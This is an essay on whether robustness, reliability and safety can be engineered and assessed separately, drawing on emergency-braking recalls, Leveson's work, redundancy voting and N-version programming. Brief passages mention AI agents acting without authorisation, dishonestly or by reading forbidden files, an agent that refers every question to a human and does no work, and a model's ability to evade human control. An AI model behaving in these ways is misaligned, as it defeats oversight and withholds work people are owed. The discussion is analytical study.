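# Robustness, reliability and safety: can they be engineered and assessed separately?

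## What the three properties mean, and what it would be to separate them

Engineers try to make machines, software and, more recently, AI systems reliable, robust and safe. Loosely, a reliable system does its job consistently, a robust one copes with difficult conditions, and a safe one does not cause unacceptable harm. The distinction matters in practice, though everyday speech and some of the technical literature blur it. For example, a car maker that buys a camera from one supplier and brakes from another would like to check each part, and each property, on its own and then combine the results. Whether that is possible depends on what the three words mean and on what "separately" means.

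Much of the vocabulary comes from computing. In 1980, committees of the IEEE Computer Society and the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint group to settle the terms. This work eventually led to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. Its umbrella term is dependability, the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Reliability and safety are separate attributes of dependability, along with availability (readiness for correct service) and some others. Robustness is only a secondary attribute, meaning dependability despite faults from outside the system.

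Other authors define the terms differently. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, treats accuracy, reliability, security and robustness as objectives that a safe AI system has to meet. The handbook entry *Safety and Robustness*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, explains robustness at one point as the preservation of safety under harsh conditions, and at another as the degree to which a system functions "reliably and accurately" under them. In definitions like these, one property already includes the other, so we need narrower definitions to ask whether a system could become more robust but less safe.

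### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Standards bodies sometimes define reliability as an all-or-nothing ability to work without failure, but Ladkin (2020) notes in *Robustness of software* that software engineers generally mean a degree of reliability, expressed as an estimated chance of failure with a level of confidence in the estimate.

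The simplest mathematical model assumes a constant failure rate, written λ. A system that is still working then has the same chance of failing in the next minute whether it is new or has run for a year. Divide a period t into n short intervals. The chance of surviving one of them is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of surviving all of them is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

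R(t) = exp(−λt),

where R(t) is the reliability over the period t. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US standards agency, gives figures for a rate of 0.01 failures per hour over 100 hours. The probability of failure within that time is 0.632, which leaves a reliability of about 0.37. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, here also 100 hours, so barely more than a third of such systems last as long as the average. The model suits the long middle stretch of a product's life, after early defects have shown themselves and before wear sets in.

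The formula has no separate term for the conditions of use, but λ depends on them. A failure rate measured on dry roads in daylight may not hold in fog. Any reliability figure therefore needs to come with its operating conditions (the users, inputs and surroundings to which it applies) and an operational profile, which records how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. For equipment that acts only in an emergency, hours of running matter less than the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective function does not act when needed.

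### Robustness

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when its inputs or conditions are disturbed, unusual or hostile. The older software sense is narrower. Since at least 1990, the IEEE has used a definition based on correct function in the presence of "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Ladkin illustrates invalid input with a hospital database in which the programmer has declared that a body temperature lies between 33 and 40 °C. An entry of 20 is invalid, as is a word where a number is required, and a robust program detects and handles both. If a nurse reads 38 but types 36, the program stores the mistake because 36 is a valid temperature. Some mature programming methods, correctly applied, guarantee that a program will never break down on invalid input, but even software that is perfectly robust in this sense can give wrong answers.

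Confusion over the word "robust" has reached the courts. *Bates v Post Office* (2019) concerned Horizon, an accounting system whose figures had helped convict British sub-postmasters of fraud. Counsel for the Post Office called Horizon robust, meaning that it worked well in the overwhelming majority of cases and that other controls would catch the rest. Ladkin objects that this is mainly a claim about reliability, plus one about back-up measures, and that the issues before the court did not explicitly include invalid input. The judge found it possible that Horizon had completed some transactions incorrectly and had shown others that never took place.

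Machine learning has stretched the word further. A learned model gets its behaviour from training examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote down. If its input is a camera picture, that input is a grid of brightness values, and a picture taken straight into a low sun is a perfectly valid grid. A check for invalid input would let it through. Researchers accordingly use "robust" for at least three other things:

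- **Small input changes.** Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from the aerospace, rail and car industries, call a system locally robust to the extent that it gives equivalent responses to similar inputs.
- **Shifted data.** The situations that the system meets in use cease to resemble those in its training data. Engineers call this distributional shift.
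- **Hostile inputs.** An attacker alters the input so as to cause an error. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues mention changes to a few pixels, invisible to a person, that lead a model to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Delseny and colleagues also define global robustness, the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. A model can be locally robust without being globally robust. For example, a model that outputs "clear road" for every image is perfectly robust locally, because it responds identically to similar inputs, but it would be useless in a car.

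### Safety

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and it is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. A camera model can misread images on a laboratory computer without injuring anyone, but the same mistakes in a moving car can kill people. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with certain outside conditions, leads to harm. For example, full braking on a motorway is a hazard because it leads to a collision if the vehicle behind is too close to stop.

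Deciding what is "unacceptable" takes a judgement that the other two definitions do not require. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dependable AI*, an overview by a German software engineering institute, mentions two widely accepted elements of that judgement for automated vehicles. The risk of death or injury should be lower than with a human in control, and the makers should have done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. A system could meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

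### An emergency brake in three versions

Automatic emergency braking shows how a system can have some of these properties and lack others. It detects an imminent collision and applies a car's brakes without waiting for the driver. Under the US federal rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must, among other things, stop without touching a stationary vehicle ahead from any test speed between 10 and 80 km/h, with no help from the driver. The rule applies to large manufacturers from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a delay to 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency pointed to tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light. A hypothetical car's emergency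 brake might rely on one camera and a learned model that picks out vehicles and pedestrians in each picture.

In one version the brake works almost every time, except when the sun is low and straight ahead, so it is reliable but not robust. One car owner's manual, ManualsLib's *Driving your vehicle*, lists sun glare among the conditions that make it harder for the camera to detect pedestrians. The US rule excludes tests in rain or fog and tests in which the car drives nearly towards or away from a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon. A maker that claims reliability only for the conditions the rule tests does not have to count the low-sun failures. If the maker extends the claim to all daylight driving, the same failures lower the reliability figure. The boundary between reliability and robustness therefore depends partly on which operating conditions the maker chooses to state.

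A second version of the brake has a camera model that works in any light and a controller specified to brake fully whenever an object lies in the lane ahead. The object is an empty cardboard box, and a loaded lorry is following ten metres behind. The car brakes fully, as specified, and the lorry hits it. This brake is robust and reliable but unsafe, because its specification doesn't cover the traffic behind the car.

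A recall in May 2026 came close to this case. Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026) describes front-camera software that could apply the brakes too early. Hyundai had received 376 reports about the system, including four of crashes in which a closely following vehicle hit the car, with four alleged injuries. The company said the software logic was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes (also quoted in *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall*, 2026). Tuning the software to prevent frontal crashes may have made rear-end crashes more likely, though the recall treats the early braking as a defect, not as correct behaviour.

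Whether a system is reliable depends on how failure is defined. Avižienis and colleagues write that a service can fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. By the second criterion, the brake in front of the lorry failed, so it can be called reliable only if it is judged solely against the written specification. Much of the dispute over whether safety is a kind of reliability depends on whether the specification is the only measure of failure.

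The last version switches itself off at the slightest sign of a camera problem, lights a warning on the dashboard and leaves the braking to the driver. It is out of action too often to be called reliable, but it never brakes without cause. It is safe if drivers notice the warning and brake for themselves, and if the comparison is with an ordinary car without the system. A driver still loses a real benefit compared with having an emergency brake that works. The US rule requires such a warning whenever the system detects a malfunction or can no longer meet its performance requirements. Testers do not run trials while the warning is lit, so collision-test results would not reflect the time a brake spends out of action. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the 2026 proposal would add procedures to verify that the system can detect a malfunction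 and alert the driver.

### Four senses of "separable"

The three brakes show that the properties are separable in definition: they differ in meaning, and a system can have one without another. Engineers who want to treat them separately usually need more than that. The properties are separable in measurement if testers can score each one separately, in design if engineers can improve one without disturbing the others, and in assurance if separate evidence for each adds up to a justified claim about the whole system. Being separable in one of these senses does not guarantee being separable in the next.

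Even when the three properties are defined separately, a measurement can mix them. Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, found that emergency braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%. Yet IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that some systems may fail to recognise people in clothing that makes them stand out to human drivers. The crash figure combines how often the brakes worked, which conditions they met and how drivers behaved, so no one can recover a robustness score from it. Counting malfunctions does not measure safety either. In 2022, the American regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in Teslas after about 300 complaints, close to Hyundai's 376 reports. It closed the inquiry in 2026 because, according to Mint's *US auto-safety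 regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), complaints had dropped sharply after software updates and the braking had generally not created a significant risk of rear-end collisions. The Tesla events involved driver-assistance features, so the comparison with Hyundai is loose, but the regulator could not have reached its conclusion from the number of complaints alone.

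Even good separate measurements of two properties don't show whether the properties can be engineered separately. Testers can easily count the pedestrians a brake fails to stop for and, separately, the times it stops for nothing. But both counts may depend on a single setting, the level of certainty at which the controller acts. If engineers lower it, the brake misses fewer pedestrians but stops more often for shadows. Avižienis and colleagues mention a similar conflict between availability and safety, and the brake that keeps switching itself off is an example.

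Assurance means producing evidence and argument that justify confidence in a property of a system. Doing this separately for each part or property may not justify confidence in the whole. Ladkin gives the example of an operation that needs a database and has several back-up procedures that need the same database. Engineers can measure how often each procedure fails and improve each one on its own, but when the database goes down, all of them fail together. This is called a common-cause failure, and its probability generally can't be worked out from the separate failure rates. A car with a second program that watches for camera faults has the same weakness if both programs read pictures from the same dazzled camera. The list of properties may also be incomplete. Delseny and colleagues discuss certifying a product by showing that it has each of a fixed set of properties, but they think it is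 difficult to prove that the set covers everything certification is meant to achieve. The brake in front of the lorry, for example, would pass an assessment of reliability and robustness alone.

### Modular and integrated assurance

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Engineers have two broad ways of building one.

Modular assurance assesses parts or properties separately and then combines the results into a claim about the whole system. For the emergency brake, the camera supplier would provide evidence about the camera model and the brake supplier about the brakes, and the car maker would combine the two.

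Integrated assurance starts from the harms the whole system could cause and uses them to determine what each part must do. For the same brake, engineers would begin with collisions, including those from behind, and work back to what the camera model, the controller and the warning light must each achieve.

Projects often mix the two. Fraunhofer IESE asks for assurance that the whole system is dependable, and also proposes giving each part its own dependability specification and linking these specifications through an assurance case. Delseny and colleagues describe how aircraft makers first define what the aircraft must do and rate how severe the loss of each function would be. That rating determines how rigorously engineers must develop the function, on a scale from E to A.

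## Arguments about whether a reliable system is a safe one

The emergency brake that stopped for a cardboard box, with a lorry close behind, did what its specification required. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied software and safety since the early 1980s, argues that engineers are wrong to expect a system to be safe because its parts don't fail. Leveson (2011) concludes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She applied the argument to software in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

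By a failure, Leveson means that a part or system does not perform its intended function, as its requirements describe it. Write F for the set of all failures and H for the set of all hazardous events. Her claim is that the two sets overlap but neither contains the other. The probability of a hazardous event is then

P(H) = P(H and F) + P(H and not F).

Making a system more reliable reduces the probability of failure, P(F), but not the probability of a hazardous event without a failure, P(H and not F). In an invented example, a car's emergency brake fails 200 times in a million journeys, and 5 of those failures are hazardous. Another 20 hazardous events occur while the brake works as specified. Preventing every failure would still leave 20 of the 25 hazardous events. Preventing only the 195 harmless failures would make the brake much more reliable without making it safer.

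### Hazards without failures

Leveson's simplest example of how a reliable system can be unsafe is a gun. Someone who fires it in a deserted place, pointing it away from themselves, endangers nobody. If the same person fires it the same way in a crowded shopping mall, people are in danger, although the gun is just as reliable. Every reliability claim comes with operating conditions, and the maker could exclude shopping malls from them, but the only reason to do so is that firing there is dangerous. The maker can't learn that by counting misfires, because the gun works perfectly well in a mall.

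A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. A chemical plant, for example, may produce its chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. Leveson calls production the plant's mission, and not poisoning people nearby a constraint on how it pursues that mission. She allows an exception for systems whose only goal is safety. But even air traffic control usually has other goals, such as handling more aircraft, which controllers can do by letting them fly closer together.

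Hazards can also arise from interactions between parts that all do their jobs. The Mars Polar Lander's software followed its requirements when it mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and cut the engines. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes near misses at busy airports, in which a pilot rightly breaks off a landing after seeing danger ahead, then comes too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. More reliable pilots would not solve this, because the pilot lacks the information needed to see the conflict. The paper's suggested remedies include different landing and take-off procedures and new runways.

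Software can also meet flawed requirements exactly. Leveson writes that in hundreds of software-related accidents, she has never seen one caused by a programming error in implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Neither testing nor formal verification (mathematical proof that a program matches its specification) would have caught the flaws in the requirements, since both only compare the program with those requirements.

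This is the testimony of an experienced investigator, but "complete" is a demanding standard, because after almost any accident someone can think of a requirement that would have prevented it. Leveson also reports that for virtually every accident she examined, a probabilistic risk assessment of the system had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Such assessments typically combine component failure rates and assume that the failures are independent. Her observation doesn't tell us how often the assessments are right, because her sample excludes systems that never had an accident. Leveson and colleagues make much the same objection to researchers who studied only organisations with good safety records. They also mention that the calculated mean time between failures for reactors of the Chernobyl design is 10,000 years, which may only show that the calculation was wrong. These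 doubts bear on how common accidents without failures are, but one genuine example is enough to show that reliability is insufficient for safety.

### Failures without hazards

Leveson also claims that a system can fail without becoming unsafe. Engineers can design a system to fail into a safe state, as with the emergency brake that switches itself off and leaves the braking to the driver. People can also be unreliable but safe. Operators have sometimes prevented an accident by ignoring a prescribed procedure that was wrong for the circumstances. Others have caused accidents by ignoring procedures, and Leveson and colleagues note that the information needed to tell the two cases apart is usually available only in hindsight. Their extreme example of an unreliable but safe system is a chemical plant that is never built, which can't produce chemicals or poison anyone.

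All this depends on the system having a safe state to fall back on. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing, because carriers usually operate where there is little other traffic and aborting is almost always safe. At a busy airport, the same manoeuvre can create a new hazard. In medicine, withholding a treatment carries its own risks, and when a ventilator stops, the failure itself endangers the patient. Some systems therefore need a certain level of reliability to be safe. Leveson has shown that others don't, which is enough to establish that reliability isn't necessary for safety in general.

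Her definition of safety raises another difficulty because *Engineering a Safer World* counts major losses of equipment, money or the mission itself as accidents, as well as deaths and injuries. The crash of an uncrewed spacecraft can therefore serve as an example. But if a lost mission is an accident, a plant that never produces anything is not obviously safe. The examples of safe but unreliable systems work better if safety means only freedom from harm to people and their surroundings.

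### Failure as the dependability tradition defines it

In their 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues treat reliability and safety as attributes of dependability. They would describe many of these cases differently, because they also count it as a failure when the specification was inadequate. By this standard, the polluting plant has failed if its function included running without poisoning the neighbours.

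They then rank failures by severity. A minor failure does about as much harm as correct service does good. A catastrophic failure does orders of magnitude more harm, or harm that nobody could sensibly weigh against the benefit. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and a fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Roughly, then, reliability concerns all failures and safety concerns the worst of them, so H lies almost entirely inside F.

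Treating reliability and safety as parts of one concept, dependability, lets engineers use the same methods for both. Avižienis and colleagues think it more useful to divide the work by method (preventing, tolerating, removing and forecasting faults) than by attribute, because the attributes tend to conflict and force trade-offs. However, the shared concept did not give the properties a common measure. In 2004 the group saw no consensus on how to measure dependability, and reported that engineers considered it infeasible or meaningless to quantify safety against accidental design mistakes because there was no accepted basis in probability theory for doing so.

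The gun fits this scheme less easily. Its function is to fire when someone pulls the trigger, and it does so in the mall. An analyst could call the shooting a failure only by expanding the system to include the shooter or the mall's security.

### When one set of statistics is enough

Zhao's *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) is a guide mainly about how often small random changes to an input alter a learned model's output. Zhao agrees with Leveson that safety is a property of the whole system, but argues that reliability and safety, though distinct, do not need separate statistical reasoning in safety-critical applications, because any failure there can lead to an unsafe outcome. Zhao therefore uses "reliability" for the rate of failures that directly affect safety.

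A failure that can lead to harm doesn't always do so, however. The probabilities of failure and of a hazardous event are the same if every failure is hazardous and no hazardous event occurs without a failure:

P(H | F) = 1 and P(H and not F) = 0.

In the invented example, the brake met neither condition, with 200 failures and 25 hazardous events. Counting only failures that affect safety, as Zhao does, reduces the 200 failures to 5 but still omits the 20 hazardous events in which the brake worked as specified. The two figures can agree only if the requirements cover every hazard. If they do cover every hazard but some failures are harmless, the failure rate is still a useful upper limit, because the system can't be hazardous more often than it fails.

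The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, one of Zhao's examples, comes close to meeting both conditions. Its purpose is safety, so it also falls under Leveson's exception. If the system does nothing when the reactor needs to shut down, that is both a failure and a hazard, so engineers can use the probability of failure on demand for both. They have to exclude needless shutdowns, which are failures but generally leave the reactor in a safe state. They also need to have chosen the right trigger. If the requirement sets the temperature limit too high, the system can meet it while the reactor core overheats.

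Research on "high-reliability organisations" treated reliability and safety as the same thing. It studied organisations with long safe records, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers in peacetime. Leveson and colleagues criticise it for confusing the two properties, but they also point out that safety was either a main goal or the whole mission of many of these organisations, which may explain the confusion. A carrier on exercises can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In wartime it has other goals, and a crew that reliably gets aircraft into the air may have to accept more danger to do so.

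Even when a system's failures and hazards are the same events, making it more reliable can make it less safe, because the remaining failures can be more severe. Leveson's example is a pressure tank. A stronger tank ruptures less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. Suppose that strengthening a tank cuts the rate from four ruptures to one per thousand years of operation, but each rupture now injures six people instead of one. Expected injuries over the thousand years rise from four to six.

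### Widening the definition of failure

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines AI reliability in much the usual way, adding only that there must be clear evidence for it, but it defines failure very broadly. Failure includes unacceptable processes as well as incorrect outcomes, so policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools all count. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over several steps using tools and software) would fail if it finished its task by reading files it had no permission to open. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels.

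| Level | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | A model, data source or piece of infrastructure malfunctions | Wrong prediction, unsupported statement, broken connection to a tool |
| Operational loop | The agent's cycle of sensing, thinking and acting breaks down, even if each output looks plausible | Wrong tool, out-of-date memory, endless retries |
| Agentic conduct | The agent's actions go beyond what people have authorised or required | Unauthorised action, dishonesty, breach of privacy |
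| Network and governance | A group of agents, or the oversight of the group, breaks down | Information lost in handovers, agents built on the same model failing together |

A single incident can involve several levels. In one example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed on its own. Pan and colleagues treat this as a reliability problem and Leveson would treat it as an unsafe interaction between parts, but they would explain how it happened in much the same way.

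The wider definition brings F and H closer together by adding hazardous behaviour that an accuracy score would miss and removing some harmless events that a stricter engineer might call failures. According to Pan and colleagues, an agent that finds a gap in its reasoning and refers the question to a human has behaved reliably. F and H still don't match exactly, because they also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, even if nobody comes to harm. An agent that referred every question to a human could also look perfectly reliable while doing no work, so someone has to judge which refusals were appropriate. Pan and colleagues include this among the things to measure.

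Having made safety part of reliability, they still score it separately. It is one of six dimensions, along with consistency, robustness, predictability, recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and undo failures) and governability (whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions). As a simple measure of risk, they propose

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where R stands for risk, not reliability. It is the chance that the agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average harm when it does. For an agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks, the expected loss per task is one cent if a typical violation costs $10, and $1,000 if it costs $1 million. Pan and colleagues add that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so a short test may well contain none of the failures that matter most to the average.

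### What remains once the terms are fixed

Much of the dispute is about words. Leveson calls the polluting plant reliable but unsafe. Avižienis and colleagues could say its specification was faulty, and Pan and colleagues could say it had violated a policy, if someone had written one. They would all agree on what the plant released and whether it should stop.

The need for someone to have written a policy is a more serious problem. Leveson points out that if nobody has specified or assumed any requirements, nothing counts as a failure. An engineer can therefore improve a reliability figure by deleting a requirement, which does not change how many people get hurt. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes a related point about a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard. If the standard did not exist,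 the car would be exactly as safe with the same rod, but it would be unwise to use the rod.

Calling a harm unacceptable is also a judgement, so who decides matters for safety as well as reliability. Pan and colleagues suggest giving an agent written procedures like those for a human operator, setting out which tools it may use, what it must not do and which actions need human confirmation. The organisation that builds or runs the agent would presumably write these procedures, and the people at risk may have no part in writing them, just as a plant's neighbours don't usually write its production targets.

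It is also doubtful that anyone can list all the harms in advance. Pan and colleagues want engineers to define failure events beforehand, so that they can record failures consistently and calculate a rate. Avižienis and colleagues accept that people may recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and they call failures "subjective and disputable". These positions are hard to reconcile. Suppose a plant records a year without failures, and doctors later discover that one of its permitted emissions was poisonous. If the definition of failure stays the same, the year's reliability figure is correct but does not reflect the poisoning. If engineers revise the definition to include the poisoning, the original figure was too high, but nobody could have known this at the time.

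A catch-all rule, such as "any harm to a person is a failure", would help engineers count harms after they happen. It would be less useful beforehand, because testers can't design a test for a harm nobody has thought of. Leveson makes this objection to simulation, which can show only that engineers have dealt with the situations they included. Rules on the list may also conflict. The doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. Engineers have to decide which rule takes priority, and they can't do that by counting violations.

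Leveson's approach has a version of the same problem. It begins by identifying the hazards of the whole system, and engineers can overlook a hazard as easily as a requirement. But starting with who could get hurt gives them a reason to look beyond the specification.

### Whether safety can be a property of an AI model

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They write that, with few exceptions, people can't answer questions about a model's safety without knowing the context of its use. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm is in the linked page, which isn't available to the model. The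 only way to stop the model from writing phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails. Even a model that produced only true statements could help to spread disinformation, because people can present those statements in a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

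This argument is much like the one about the gun in the shopping mall, and it is convincing for deliberate misuse. An agent that can open links and remember earlier tasks has more context than a model that sees only a request for an email, but a criminal can withhold that context. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept a few exceptions for misuse. For example, they think it is important that models refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

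Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it makes sense to place some safety measures in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes skill. This is a good point about where to put safeguards, but it doesn't show that safety is a property of the model. Better brakes can make a car safer, but no one could tell how safe a car is by examining its brakes alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with most of O'Keefe's reply, since they don't regard work on models as useless.

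A stronger reply is that some hazards accompany a model into almost every use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. "Downstream" work assesses a system in its context of use, such as the roads and weather that a self-driving car will meet. "Upstream" work looks at dangers that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make bombs. Leveson accepts that a component can have hazards of its own, such as a valve's sharp edges that cut the people who handle it, but she considers them minor compared with what the valve might do in a nuclear plant. A model's ability to evade human control, however, may be a serious hazard in itself, and the developer can look for it once instead of leaving every customer to do so. The amount of harm would still depend on where the model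 is used, since a model with access to a company's servers could do far more damage than the same model on an isolated computer.

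## Redundancy: where safety and reliability trade off in numbers

In a protective system, engineers can calculate how much reliability they give up to gain safety. A chemical reactor, for example, may have an emergency shutdown that cuts off the feed when the pressure gets too high. Since any sensor can fail, the plant installs several channels, each with its own sensor and its own electronics to determine whether a shutdown is needed. A voting rule sets how many channels must signal a shutdown before it happens. Under a one-out-of-two rule, either of two channels can shut the reactor down. Two-out-of-two requires both channels, and two-out-of-three requires any two of three.

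A reactor's shutdown system can fail to act when it is needed, which threatens safety. The chance of this is its probability of failure on demand. The system can also shut down the reactor when there is no danger, which engineers call a false trip. This mostly reduces availability, because the plant produces nothing until staff restart it.

### Three voting rules

Suppose each channel misses a real demand with probability q = 0.01 and gives a false signal in a given year with probability f = 0.02. Suppose also that the channels fail independently, so a failure in one doesn't change the probability of failure in the others.

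A one-out-of-two system misses a demand only if both channels miss it, which has probability q² = 0.0001. It trips falsely if either channel does, with probability 1 − (1 − f)², or about 0.04. For two-out-of-two the formulas swap places: the chance of a miss is 1 − (1 − q)², about 0.02, and the chance of a false trip is f² = 0.0004. A two-out-of-three system misses a demand when at least two channels miss it:

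3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 0.0003.

The same formula with f in place of q gives about 0.0012 for false trips.

| Voting rule | Chance of missing a real demand | Chance of a false trip in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

In the false-trip figures for two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three, two false signals in the same year count as simultaneous, as if each stayed on until an annual inspection. If staff cleared every false signal within a day, the two-out-of-two figure would fall to about two in a million.

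If either of two channels can trip the plant alone (one-out-of-two), the plant can have a hundred times fewer misses than with one channel, but twice as many false trips. If both channels must agree, it can have fifty times fewer false trips, but twice as many misses. The hardware is identical in both cases, so no one could tell which system is safer from the quality of the channels. A third channel eases the conflict, since two-out-of-three voting gives fewer misses and fewer false trips than a single channel, but it still misses three times as many demands as one-out-of-two.

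### When a false trip is dangerous

A needless shutdown is usually safe for a reactor, but needless braking can cause a crash, as the Hyundai recall suggested. Two early systems each used a pair of separately written programs, and engineers had to decide what should happen when the two disagreed. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, a disagreement turned signals red, and a train can wait at a red signal. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the control system for the wing slats and flaps. That was acceptable only because the crew had back-up procedures for continuing the flight and landing safely.

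When false trips can cause accidents, they belong in the safety calculation too. Let d be the number of real demands per year, and suppose every missed demand causes an accident. Let c be the chance that a false trip causes an equally bad one. The expected number of accidents per year is then

A = d × P(miss) + c × P(false trip).

Suppose a real demand comes once in ten years, so d = 0.1. If false trips are harmless, one-out-of-two is the safest of the three rules. If one false trip in 100 causes an accident (c = 0.01), one-out-of-two leads to about four accidents in 10,000 years and two-out-of-three to about four in 100,000 years. Two-out-of-three becomes safer than one-out-of-two once c exceeds about 1 in 2,000. Above about 1 in 20, even two-out-of-two is safer than one-out-of-two. Engineers can't find c by testing the channels, because it depends on things like how closely other cars follow.

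### Failures with a common cause

All these figures hold only if there are no common-cause failures. But both pressure sensors may share a pipe that gets blocked, and one aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

A simple way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's misses comes from a cause that disables every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. For one-out-of-two,

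P(miss) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause (β = 0.1), the probability that both channels miss is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent channels. The common cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of these joint misses. Adding a third channel, with any one of the three able to trip the system, would only reduce the figure to 0.0010. Halving β would reduce it to about 0.0006, so the plant would do better to spend its money on a separate pipe or a different make of sensor than on a third channel.

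The common cause also strengthens the case for two-out-of-three voting. Two-out-of-three now misses about 0.12% of demands, barely more than one-out-of-two, and still has far fewer false trips.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Hardware often fails because parts wear out, and two sensors seldom wear out at the same moment. But if a program has a bug, two computers running it will give the same wrong answer to the same input. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in the 1970s, programmers working separately therefore write several versions of the program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. People who calculated the benefit usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

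Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

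Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Shared teaching doesn't explain the common faults, because they all involved programs from both universities.

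Avižienis and several former students criticized the experiment for years. They said that classroom programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 tests were far too few, and that the program was too small to allow much variety. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), they found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed from six versions before acceptance.

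In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their average version failed on only 0.0007 of inputs, much less often than the versions in those of the critics' experiments that had published failure rates. The 200 tests were an entry check that came after the students' own testing. UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. Their best point is that the critics had counted identical faults, but quite different faults can also cause the coincident failures that defeat a voter. The UCLA group had published no test of independence. A NASA group led by David Eckhardt tested it on 20 versions and also rejected it, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. That group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

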